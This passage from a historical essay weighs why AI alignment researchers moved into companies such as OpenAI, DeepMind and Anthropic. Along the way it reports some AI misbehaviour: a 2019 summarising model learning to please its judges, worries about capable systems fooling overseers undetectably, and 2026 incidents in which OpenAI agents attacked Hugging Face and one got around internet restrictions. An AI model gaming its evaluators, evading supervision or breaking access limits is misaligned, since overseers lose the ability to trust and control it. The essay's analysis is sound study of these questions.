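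The plans for scalable oversight also needed language. The three main proposals of 2018 all used AI to help people supervise AI:

- In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of an AI model. The model then learns to produce the combined answer by itself, and the process repeats with harder questions.
- In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person judges which one is right.
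- In recursive reward modelling, researchers use human feedback to train AI assistants, and those assistants help people judge the next, more capable system.

Some alignment plans required a model to break down a question or argue for an answer. An Atari agent can't do either, so nobody could properly test these plans without a good language model.

Ziegler and colleagues started with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict text. Their version had 774 million parameters (the numbers that a network adjusts during training). They paid people to choose the best of four continuations of a passage, and used those choices to train a reward model that scored GPT-2's output. They also penalised the model for drifting too far from the original GPT-2, partly because the reward model was unreliable on text unlike its training data. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the trained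 model's continuations to the original model's 86% of the time.

Summaries were harder. After training on 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the text. People liked these summaries better than human-written ones, but not better than the first three sentences of the article. The researchers suspected that some people were checking accuracy by looking for copied sentences, which had taught the model to copy.

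Another OpenAI team, led by Christiano, tried summaries again in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), with closer supervision of the people giving feedback. They used models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters and collected almost 65,000 comparisons. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better still.

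Feedback mattered more than size in that experiment, but size also helped. Both findings soon had commercial value, because OpenAI used the same method for InstructGPT in 2022.

### Anthropic's case for the largest models

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) made the clearest case that it was time to work on real systems. They thought researchers who could try to solve a problem directly needed a good excuse not to. "Historically we had such an excuse", they wrote, because there was no highly capable general AI to study. They argued that large language models had removed that excuse.

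They tested seven language models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest took about 4,000 times as much computation to train as the smallest. One simple method was to begin every conversation with a long prompt containing 14 invented examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Small models often got worse at other tasks with this prompt, apparently because it confused them, while large models performed about as well as without it.

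This result supports the claim that alignment researchers need large models. Researchers with only small models might have concluded that making a model behave well also makes it less capable. Learning from rankings also worked better than imitating good examples, often by a margin that grew with model size. Askell and colleagues tested how well models behaved in conversation, so their results are weak evidence about systems that could plan to evade supervision.

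The company's fullest statement of its reasons was Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Anthropic admitted that safety experiments don't automatically require frontier models, meaning the most capable ones that exist. In a different world, researchers might learn everything they needed from small models. It gave four reasons why this wasn't the case:

- The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability.
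- Some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic's examples were debate and Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and corrects its own answers using a written list of principles.
- Researchers care about future models, so they need to know how safety methods change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to prove it.

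Anthropic also admitted that safety research on frontier models could speed up the deployment of dangerous AI. It said it had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and had put safety research ahead of releasing it to the public.

The reasons are plausible, but Anthropic had an interest in them because it needed to explain why it built models it considered potentially dangerous. The second reason is the easiest to check because it concerns particular methods. The first is a prediction about systems that nobody had built by 2023.

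### What the work needed, year by year

The early company papers describe work that could have been done elsewhere, which is evidence against the claim that researchers joined companies because they needed the companies' models. *Safely Interruptible Agents* was mathematics. Leike and colleagues put their gridworlds online for anyone to use, and the agents in them had only four possible moves, as *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes.

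The 2017 experiments with human feedback were also cheap enough for a doctoral student to pay for. Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari agents on a rented machine with one graphics processor. A run took about a day and cost about $25. Five thousand comparisons took around five hours of labour, or $36 at the US minimum wage.

| Year | Researchers | What they trained | What outsiders could do |
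|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | Agents for simulated robots and Atari games | Repeat the experiments on a rented machine |
| 2017 | Leike and colleagues | Agents on grids of at most 10 by 10 squares | Repeat the experiments with the public code |
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | A language model with 774 million parameters | Run the public code on a model with 124 million parameters |
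| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Language models with up to 6.7 billion parameters | Run the 1.3-billion-parameter models and reuse the comparisons |
| 2021 | Askell and colleagues | Language models with up to 52 billion parameters | Use the test questions |

2020 is the best date for when leading alignment experiments began to need company models. The 2019 work is a borderline case, because outsiders could use the same method on a smaller model. In 2020, OpenAI's best results came from a model that it didn't release. Human feedback had also become more expensive. The 2020 work used almost twelve times as many comparisons as the Atari games had needed, and each one involved reading a post and two summaries instead of watching two short clips.

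Access to large models therefore can't explain the moves of 2016 to 2018. When Amodei went to OpenAI and Leike worked on safety at DeepMind, the experiments they published would have run on university computers. Companies may instead have attracted researchers with good engineers, colleagues with the same interests or higher pay.

A defender of the explanation could reply that these researchers expected the best models to end up inside companies, so it made sense to join early. Anthropic says that some of its founders noticed in the mid-2010s that larger AI systems were consistently smarter. They may have foreseen this, but Anthropic's statement dates from 2023, when the prediction had already come true. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) recommended small experiments and didn't suggest that safety researchers would soon need the largest models.

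The earlier work of Anthropic's founders also complicates the idea that researchers followed the models. By Anthropic's account, in 2019 several of them developed scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more computation and data, and then led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time. Some of the people who argued that safety research needed large models had therefore helped to create them, and after leaving OpenAI they started a company that built more.

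Christiano's career is evidence against the strict version of the claim. Filan (2021), who interviewed him, says he joined OpenAI after finishing his PhD in 2017 and eventually ran its language model alignment team. He left to start a nonprofit around the end of 2020, the year his team's work began to depend on OpenAI's models. He evidently thought he could still do useful alignment research outside a company.

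### Working from outside

After 2020, outsiders could no longer run some experiments, but they could still run others. OpenAI sold access to its models over the internet and let customers fine-tune some of them, or train them further on their own examples. For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), researchers outside OpenAI took Reddit posts from the data that Stiennon and colleagues had used, and had OpenAI's InstructGPT model improve summaries of them in response to people's written comments. They then fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 on the improved summaries. It had 175 billion parameters, more than three times as many as any model in Anthropic's 2021 paper.

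The researchers were limited in what they could learn as OpenAI customers. OpenAI didn't disclose the sizes of the models it sold, so they relied on estimates from EleutherAI, a group that builds open models. They also couldn't see the calculations inside the models, which ruled out the kind of interpretability work that Olah's group did at Anthropic. And OpenAI could withdraw a model or change its terms at any time.

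Open models filled part of this gap. EleutherAI released one with about 6 billion parameters in June 2021, nine months after OpenAI's summary experiments with a model of roughly that size. Outsiders could sometimes repeat the companies' experiments within a year, although by then the companies were working on much larger models. Outsiders could do the most on questions that don't depend on having the newest model. For *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, published in June 2026, participants in SPAR, an AI safety research programme, studied language models in DeepMind's earlier gridworlds.

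Researchers therefore needed company models most when they studied how safety methods behave at the largest scale or examined the internals of the newest models. Both kinds of work became important after 2020. Outsiders were at a disadvantage in much of the other research but could still contribute.

### MIRI's objection

MIRI's researchers didn't reject machine learning altogether. In 2016 the institute published a second agenda, on aligning advanced machine learning systems, with eight areas of research. But Taylor and colleagues (2016) insisted that a solution has to work on systems much more capable than the existing ones. They considered a method inadequate if it worked only because the system hadn't yet discovered some fact or thought of some strategy.

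RLHF has trouble meeting this standard. In the backflip experiment, a person could see whether the robot had landed on its feet. In the 2019 summary experiment, the model found a way to please the people judging it, and the researchers noticed because they could read the summaries. A much more capable system might find a way to please its judges that nobody notices. Experiments on current models could go well for years without revealing this problem, because current models can't yet please their judges undetected.

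Christiano agreed that the danger was serious, but he didn't think it made the experiments pointless. In his 2016 essay he wrote that some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought prosaic AGI was probably impossible to align. He answered that proving a problem has no solution is very hard, because it means ruling out every possible approach, and nobody had come close to doing that.

Christiano and MIRI also had different ideas of success. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he thought MIRI wanted a guarantee that nobody would ever create an unaligned intelligence. He wanted only to leave the next generation of intelligent systems in at least as good a position as people were in when they built them. In his view, researchers need to align systems somewhat more capable than themselves, and those systems can then help align their successors. Experiments on current models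 are a reasonable start on this plan, but only a small step towards MIRI's guarantee.

Askell and colleagues shared the concern that very capable AI would be different in kind, but they thought the best way to start was to align current models and then see what changed as the models grew. If researchers kept failing, they would learn which parts of the problem were hardest, and the failure would be a good argument for more caution.

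Anthropic conceded a large part of MIRI's point in 2023. It compared the problem to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can't spot a grandmaster's. It also wrote that, until AI becomes very powerful, a world in which alignment is practically impossible might look like one in which it is easy. If so, good results on 2023 models can't show which of those worlds is the real one.

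MIRI questioned whether the experiments would work, which doesn't explain why people moved. Researchers who believed they needed large models had a reason to join a company even if they were wrong. Some clearly believed this from 2020 onwards, since Anthropic's founders gave the need for large models as a major reason for the company to exist.

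## The case that researchers joined to influence the companies

A wish for influence explains why safety researchers joined OpenAI and DeepMind between 2016 and 2018 better than the need for large models does. Researchers who thought one of these organisations might build the first very powerful AI had a reason to join early, because employees would have some say in how it was built and when to hold back.

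This explanation also covers donors, who don't run experiments at all, and the best-documented case is a donor's.

### Open Philanthropy's board seat

OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with a broader proposal. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced $30 million in general support over three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee safety and governance work.

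Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, and relatively little from the money itself. Its reasoning went roughly like this:

- Work on AI risk matters most if transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, arrives within about 20 years.
- If it does arrive that soon, OpenAI will probably have far more influence over what happens than organisations that only work on reducing risk.
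- Few organisations were openly trying to build transformative AI, doing leading research and employing top researchers. OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best.
- Nobody can plan well ten years ahead. A close relationship with OpenAI would help in many different futures, so it was a better bet than any single line of research.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, was trying to increase the amount of safety research at an AI developer. Karnofsky planned to visit the developer about once a week and argue for alignment research, policy analysis and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped that the partnership would make safety work more respectable and improve career options for people who wanted to do it.

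The same document disclosed some awkward relationships. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had picked OpenAI and DeepMind largely based on its technical advisers' views, although it didn't say which advisers. OpenAI staff also reviewed the document before publication. The grant is therefore strong evidence of what this group intended, but it gives little reason to think that disinterested observers expected the plan to work.

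Open Philanthropy planned to assess after three years whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, but it doesn't appear to have published the result. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, helped to start Anthropic.

### The career advice

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Open Philanthropy became its largest funder. 80,000 Hours began to promote AI safety in April 2016 with *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer*, which put total funding for the research at well under $10 million a year. A year later its director of research, Robert Wiblin, estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide worked directly on the problem, and wrote that researchers were now scarcer than money. He said people in the field mostly worked in universities and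 at technology companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI.

The advice soon became more practical. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, Wiblin (2017) interviewed Amodei partly about how to train for a job at OpenAI or DeepMind. In another episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Jan Leike explained how to join him at DeepMind. His advice included publishing a paper before applying for a PhD.

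Amodei's reasons for joining OpenAI were less strategic than Open Philanthropy's. He told Wiblin that OpenAI had talented researchers and was a good place to think about safety alongside ongoing AI research. He also described some work on getting AI organisations to cooperate with each other and with policymakers. At the time, OpenAI had about 55 staff, and its safety team consisted of Amodei and Christiano, with a third person about to start.

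Later, 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone worried about AI risk should take a job that makes AI more capable. Eleven replied, and *Anonymous advice* printed their answers in full. One thought that having more people concerned about safety inside the companies could build the political will to deal with it, but would recommend lobbying from a capabilities job only to someone very senior. This person also warned that new recruits might make friends with AI researchers and come to think the risk was overblown without hearing a good argument for that view. Another thought that working on capabilities gave up the moral pressure conscientious people could create by all refusing to do it.

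80,000 Hours published its full review of jobs at AI companies in June 2023, listing the chance to shape a company's approach to governance, security and standards as one of the main advantages. It started revising the review in May 2024 because the events of the past year had made it more worried about these jobs (Koehler, 2024). The revised version of *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) dropped that advantage from its summary and advised that influencing a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join.

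80,000 Hours still thought some safety jobs at these companies were among the most valuable in the world, but its reasons were now mostly access to better models, more computing power and stronger colleagues, rather than influence over the companies. Nobody knows how many people took a job because of this advice, but it shows how an organisation that had argued for joining for years now saw the case.

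### How influence is supposed to work

Researchers can influence a company most directly by being there when it makes decisions. Outside critics usually hear about a new model only after the company has trained it. A safety researcher at the right meeting can object earlier, when it is easier to change course. If being there gives researchers influence, there should be cases where a company delayed or dropped something it wanted to do and people who were present credit the safety staff.

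Insiders can also shape norms. If one company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, its competitors may make the same promise to avoid looking careless. Evidence of this influence would be a rule that spreads to other companies and survives once following it starts to hurt their business.

Safety methods are easier to get into products if their inventors work for the company that makes the products. This is the easiest kind of influence to check. OpenAI used RLHF, which its safety researchers had helped to develop, to train InstructGPT and then ChatGPT, so safety researchers clearly influenced how companies trained their models. Critics reply that RLHF also sped up progress in capabilities, which is a separate issue from whether the researchers had influence.

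Employees may learn about dangers before anyone else, and they can complain internally, resign or tell the public. This counts as influence only if they reveal something that outsiders didn't know and somebody acts on it.

In each of these cases, the company might have done the same thing without the researchers. Lawyers, bad publicity or founders who were already cautious can also delay a release.

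### Early objections

Scott Alexander criticised OpenAI within a week of its launch, in the Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't bother. Dr. Amoral will win any fair race because testing takes time. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good. But OpenAI planned to give its work away, so Dr. Amoral could download Dr. Good's results and skip the testing.

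The argument depends on a fast transition from weak to very powerful AI. Alexander accepted that OpenAI's plan made more sense if progress was slow and the systems were easy to control. He also knew that some of OpenAI's backers had read Bostrom and took the danger seriously. From conversations with people in the field, he suspected that competition was increasing and that OpenAI was a desperate, risky attempt to get ahead so that at least some safety research could happen. This explanation is close to the influence argument, though Alexander found it frightening.

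Ben Hoffman, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, objected to the board seat soon after the grant. He argued that OpenAI did harm whether or not its research was relevant to superintelligence:

- If it was relevant, DeepMind now had a close competitor. A developer with a comfortable lead can stop to check its work, but one with a rival just behind it may not dare to.
- If it wasn't relevant, which Hoffman thought more likely, OpenAI was taking money, talent and attention away from MIRI and FHI.

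Hoffman also pointed out that Open Philanthropy didn't claim OpenAI was short of money. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), he argued that OpenAI's real gain from the deal was an endorsement. By his count, the grant was bigger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

A commenter on Hoffman's first post replied that safety-minded staff, and now Karnofsky, had already changed OpenAI so that it respected openness only as long as it was safe. Hoffman answered that private assurances from insiders are worth little compared with institutional incentives.

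The commenter was right that OpenAI had become less committed to openness, but it is hard to credit the safety staff with the change. Open Philanthropy had noticed it before making the grant, so Karnofsky can't have caused it. According to emails that OpenAI released in 2024, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote in January 2016, before Amodei joined that July, that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI.

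### Hilton's reply

Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI, answered a later round of criticism in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022). He estimated that OpenAI had about 100 researchers working on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy, and that researchers were around half the organisation. That made alignment researchers about a fifth of the researchers and a tenth of the staff. In 2017 the safety team had been two people out of 55, or less than 4%. Someone who joined OpenAI to increase its alignment work could reasonably have been pleased with this growth.

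Hilton's post also gives moderate support to the claim about motives. He thought that a minority of OpenAI's employees had joined mainly to reduce existential risk, but that this was a substantial motive for a larger proportion of the people in safety jobs. He based this on his impressions, not on a survey.

Hilton also corrected the common belief that most of OpenAI's alignment researchers had left for Anthropic. Of the seven people on the main alignment team at the time of the split, four were still at OpenAI in 2022 and none had gone to Anthropic. The count leaves out interpretability, and he agreed that most of OpenAI's interpretability research stopped after Chris Olah left.

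Hilton believed that OpenAI's leaders cared about existential risk, and he noted that Sutskever had recently started spending half his time on safety. But Sam Altman and Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief executive and chief technology officer, had reviewed a draft of the post. In March 2026 Hilton added a note that many of its claims were no longer true and that he no longer held many of its opinions. He warned readers that OpenAI and its leaders had "a strong tendency to make misleading statements".

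### GPT-2 and the scaling policies

Researchers could have joined to influence the companies even if that plan failed, but the outcomes show whether it was reasonable to keep joining.

The staged release of GPT-2 is modest evidence that safety researchers influenced OpenAI. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but published only a small version, because it worried that people would use the full one to produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions over the following months and the whole model in November. Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, so a safety researcher was close to the decision. But GPT-2 wasn't a product, so OpenAI gave up little by delaying its release, and Sutskever had already expected OpenAI to publish less.

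Anthropic's "responsible scaling policy" is a better example of influence on industry norms. Published in 2023, it tied the development of more capable models to stronger safeguards. According to 80,000 Hours, it seems to have influenced OpenAI and DeepMind, which produced similar frameworks within about a year. No law required any of the three companies to adopt these policies.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This counts strongly against the more ambitious version of the influence argument. Anthropic's leaders had worked on safety for years and didn't need to persuade a sceptical boss, but, like Alexander's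 Dr. Good, they faced competition that limited what they were willing to promise.

### The board crisis and the end of two teams

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors who removed him included Sutskever and Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and Sutskever and Toner lost their board seats.

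Open Philanthropy had wanted a board seat in 2017, and the board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but it could not sustain a dismissal that both staff and investors opposed. Hilton's estimate that only a minority of employees had joined mainly because of existential risk may help explain why so few took the board's side. The crisis is evidence against relying on formal control for influence. It is weaker evidence about whether OpenAI would have listened to a safety argument, because the board complained about Altman's honesty, not a particular danger.

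OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted about ten months of its planned four years. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This is probably the clearest evidence against the influence argument, because the chief scientist co-led the team and OpenAI had publicly promised it computing power, yet it still couldn't rely on getting what it needed.

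The resignations did help warn outsiders. Until that month, OpenAI had used financial pressure to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company or reveal that they had signed. It ended the practice after a public outcry. This supports the case for influence through warnings, but it also means that for years former employees who doubted the company couldn't easily say so, and the public heard mostly from people who still worked there.

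The end of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team in February 2026 is much weaker evidence. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, reports that six or seven people moved to other teams, and that OpenAI called it a routine reorganisation. They may have continued doing similar work. Later that year, OpenAI put one executive in charge of both research and safety when its head of safety left, according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. This might bring safety closer to the important decisions, or it might leave nobody senior whose only job is to argue for it. It can even be unclear whether a team has closed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes how the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic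 risks, while OpenAI insisted that the team still existed.

### The pauses and the open letter

OpenAI's pauses in training in 2026 are hard to credit to its researchers, although ten years earlier, companies delaying training for safety reasons would have seemed a triumph for the researchers who had joined them. The pauses followed incidents after which any company might have done the same, if only to avoid lawsuits and new regulations. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks after its own AI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). It stopped more training in September after an agent got around its internet restrictions (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026).

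Anthropic's delay is easier to connect to a safety researcher because Amodei runs the company. On 30 November 2026 he announced that it would delay pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* (2026). He called this a very substantial delay when the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is evidence of influence, and it was a significant sacrifice. But Amodei had gained this power by founding another competitor, adding to the kind of race that Hoffman had warned about. He also asked Congress to let the government halt dangerous projects, so he evidently didn't think voluntary delays were enough.

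Many employees had reached a similar conclusion by July. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They asked only for the means to slow AI down, although ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) described the statement as a call to do so. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and John Schulman, who had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016.

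The letter is good evidence that insiders can warn the public with an authority that outsiders lack. It is also evidence against relying on influence inside a single company, because the signatories wrote that each company faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down, and they took their request to the government.

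## The case that the companies absorbed alignment research and changed its meaning

Richard Ngo joined DeepMind's safety team in 2018, left in 2020 to do research at Cambridge, and moved to OpenAI in 2021, where he apparently worked on governance. His essay *What just happened?*, which was online by 24 August 2026, is the fullest statement of the view that much of the work that grew inside the companies under the name of alignment was capabilities research. He thinks that over the previous decade alignment researchers did a great deal to speed up AI, and the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning.

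If Ngo is right, alignment research moved from the institutes to the companies partly because the label came to cover different work. The people who trained OpenAI's and DeepMind's chatbots in 2022 would count as alignment researchers, although their work had little to do with the questions MIRI published in 2014.

Ngo saw some of these events, but he also relies on what former colleagues told him and on two books, Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) and Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*. He disputes details in both. He includes himself in the criticism, and says that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he went to OpenAI.

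### How the meaning could change

Many people in the field judged a project by whether it would advance alignment more than capabilities. Ngo thinks it was too easy to argue that a project met this standard. A researcher can nearly always imagine some future in which a project does more good than harm, and will probably try harder to imagine one if the project is exciting and well paid.

Ngo's main example is the "overhang" argument, which says that if AI companies leave some easy improvements undone, somebody may later make them all at once, and AI would then improve dangerously fast. On this view, it seems safer to make them now, while the systems are weak. Ngo objects that people used this argument to defend speeding up whatever they happened to work on, and assumed that something else would hold progress back later. He compares them to an investor who says the market is in a bubble but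 promises to sell just before the crash.

One reader replied that the argument was about why AI should improve more slowly once it is close to dangerous, not about when powerful AI arrives, so it could still be true even if the work brings that moment forward. This is a fair correction, but it doesn't address Ngo's complaint about how people used the argument.

Ngo also blames the field's reluctance to criticise powerful people. He could find no public criticism of OpenAI that Christiano made while working there. Ngo also discovered that he himself had once strongly downvoted a forum post that raised the subject, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

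A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff gave a more concrete example in a comment on Ngo's essay. Around 2018, the company advised researchers who were asked about existential risk to dismiss such talk as unhelpful alarmism and turn to the benefits of AI for health or the climate. Relaxing this guidance took months of internal lobbying. The commenter blamed the middle layers of the organisation, not its leaders. This is one person's recollection, but it describes a company practice, so it is better evidence than Ngo's guesses about people's motives.

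Ngo argues that the field tended to produce the opposite of its stated goals, which he calls "pessimization", and that people who do this shouldn't have great power. He doesn't claim to know that faster AI progress was bad for the world. *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure*, an earlier essay about activist groups, argues that ordinary mistakes explain most such cases. Ordinary mistakes might explain this case too, but alignment research could have drifted into product work just as easily that way.

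### OpenAI, from feedback to ChatGPT

By 2018 Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike each had a proposal for scalable oversight. Ngo complains that the engineering they did had little to do with those proposals. For instance, Christiano's case for amplification relied heavily on the idea that it is safe to imitate people, but the researchers added reinforcement learning because it worked better. Ngo thinks a far-sighted researcher who cared only about capabilities would have done much the same.

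Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defends the work but gives a similar account of where it led. He had considered starting with feedback generated by a program, until Dario Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more compelling. He hoped to have a version for language models by mid-2018 and a prototype of amplification by the end of that year, but both timelines were about two and a half times too optimistic.

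Irving's team finished its first language model project in 2019. Irving then left for DeepMind, and Christiano's team improved the method until it seemed ready for production. Some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products, and a separate team formed under Ryan Lowe to do this work. The alignment project became a product project through a few small steps that each probably seemed reasonable.

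Ngo also cites Amodei's push at OpenAI to scale up from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and GPT-3, partly on the grounds that better models would help alignment research. According to Hao, Amodei told her in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Mallaby quotes Irving as saying that the researchers struggled to get language models to follow instructions, so they decided to make the models stronger. Amodei then led the work to train GPT-3 on 10,000 graphics processors. Ngo understands that he also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

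Not all the safety researchers agreed with this. Mallaby lists Christiano among the people who favoured aggressive scaling, but Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2.

Ngo had to retract one of his claims about Amodei. He had presented OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws as proof that Amodei wouldn't hold back even a result that would obviously speed up AI development. Readers pointed out that OpenAI had kept the work unpublished for about six months, and one had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it at all. Ngo had inferred Amodei's motives from the paper's publication, and much of his essay infers motives from outcomes in the same way.

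Ngo's account of WebGPT is better supported. In 2021 John Schulman was developing WebGPT, which let GPT models browse the internet. Ngo remembers him calling it an alignment project, roughly because a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined him, including Jacob Hilton. As far as Ngo knows, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code. A researcher from the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". It had the same question-and-answer format and training with human feedback, without the unreliable browsing.

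A researcher from OpenAI's reinforcement learning team commented on the essay that he had argued with everyone involved at the time, because he thought the honesty argument was obviously weak. So the people who worked on WebGPT had heard the objection before ChatGPT existed.

### DeepMind and Geoffrey Irving

Ngo's strongest case is DeepMind, where a safety researcher seems to have redirected a company that was interested in something else. Its senior scientists, especially Demis Hassabis and David Silver, had strong views about which algorithms would lead to AGI, and the few people there who thought seriously about AGI mostly expected it to need some kind of body. Shane Legg had founded both the technical safety team and a secretive "AGI team", which trained AI systems to control characters in simulated worlds. As Ngo remembers it, the only people at DeepMind working on language around 2018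 and 2019 were doing so in game-like environments. The company paid little attention to GPT-1 or even GPT-2.

Irving knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. According to Mallaby, he couldn't say so explicitly, but he told his new colleagues that they had to catch up. Hassabis thought language was of limited value to a system with no experience of the physical world. Irving answered that language contains the knowledge of people who have that experience.

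In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. The Sparrow paper's title presents the work as improving the alignment of dialogue agents, but Ngo says it was also important for Gemini, Google's later family of models. Hassabis said he had expected Sparrow to fail because the method seemed too easy, and concluded, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

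Some people at DeepMind argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than the company's reinforcement learning agents. Ngo thinks they can't have been sincere, because the alignment researchers at all three companies went on to add reinforcement learning to their language models. That seems too harsh, since someone could reasonably fear agents that learn everything from rewards in a simulated world and still think it fairly safe to adjust a language model with human ratings. Christiano suspects that RLHF and imitation differ only a little in risk when the resulting models are equally useful, though he is uncertain.

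Irving later moved to the UK government's AI Security Institute. In a passage Ngo quotes, he wrote that safety work inside companies both improves safety and speeds up AI. He thought the arguments for accepting this were correct in many cases but found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

### Helpful and harmless at Anthropic

Anthropic argued in a 2021 paper that researchers should work on aligning real, general language models. Ngo replies that Anthropic had no assistant to align when it began, so it was inventing one to make it helpful, honest and harmless. Customers also pay for helpfulness, so any progress on it counts as both alignment and product development. Anthropic's next paper on the subject trained an assistant with RLHF, much as OpenAI did for InstructGPT and DeepMind did for Sparrow.

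The goal of harmlessness changed the field in a different way. Ngo says the main examples of harm in the early papers involved gender bias, insulting language and opinions on gay marriage. He regards much of this work as political censorship. Many readers will disagree, but preventing offensive answers is still a different problem from keeping control of a system more capable than its designers.

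OpenAI's work on harmful content began with stopping early users from getting its models to write pornography. A separate team under Lilian Weng later built safeguards and monitoring for the company's products. In Ngo's experience, most of OpenAI's alignment researchers considered this work a step towards safeguards against more serious risks. They may have been right, but as a result "safety" at an AI company could now mean protecting its brand.

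Ngo's last complaint about Anthropic is that RLHF was supposed to lead to better methods of oversight, and "this next thing never came". Anthropic instead handed more of the judging to AI systems, which criticised answers in Constitutional AI, wrote tests for other models and helped to look for bad behaviour. This is closer to the original plan than he allows, because all three proposals of 2018 used AI to help people supervise AI. But there is still no good reason to trust these systems, and Ngo doubts that Anthropic can reliably track whether even its current models are deceiving it.

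Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude is evidence against this view. The company had a working chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a company interested only in the product would probably have released it. Ngo credits Anthropic for waiting.

### What InstructGPT showed

InstructGPT, from 2022, is the main experimental evidence that alignment research made language models more commercially valuable. OpenAI first used supervised learning to fine-tune GPT-3 to imitate good answers that people had written, then trained it further with RLHF.

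In the best-known InstructGPT result, OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A small model is much cheaper to run, so a company that sells access to its models would have been very interested in this result whatever it thought about alignment.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from RLHF. The small model had been through both stages of training, so part of its advantage over GPT-3 may have come from the written examples. Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, told Ngo that the result was probably overfitted, because the training had taught the model to please OpenAI's own raters. Ngo first thought this didn't matter much, because even a much smaller gap in size between the models would show that RLHF was important. When a reader questioned this, he accepted that overfitting could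 plausibly bring the number "a long way down". The raters judged how good the answers were, so their preferences don't show how many people would pay for them.

### The argument over ChatGPT

Christiano's 2023 post came out about two months after ChatGPT, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, challenged it in the comments. He claimed that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano thought people had failed to notice how good language models already were, and that OpenAI had given them a free and convenient way to find out. In his view, the effect would have been much the same if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to imitate good conversations instead.

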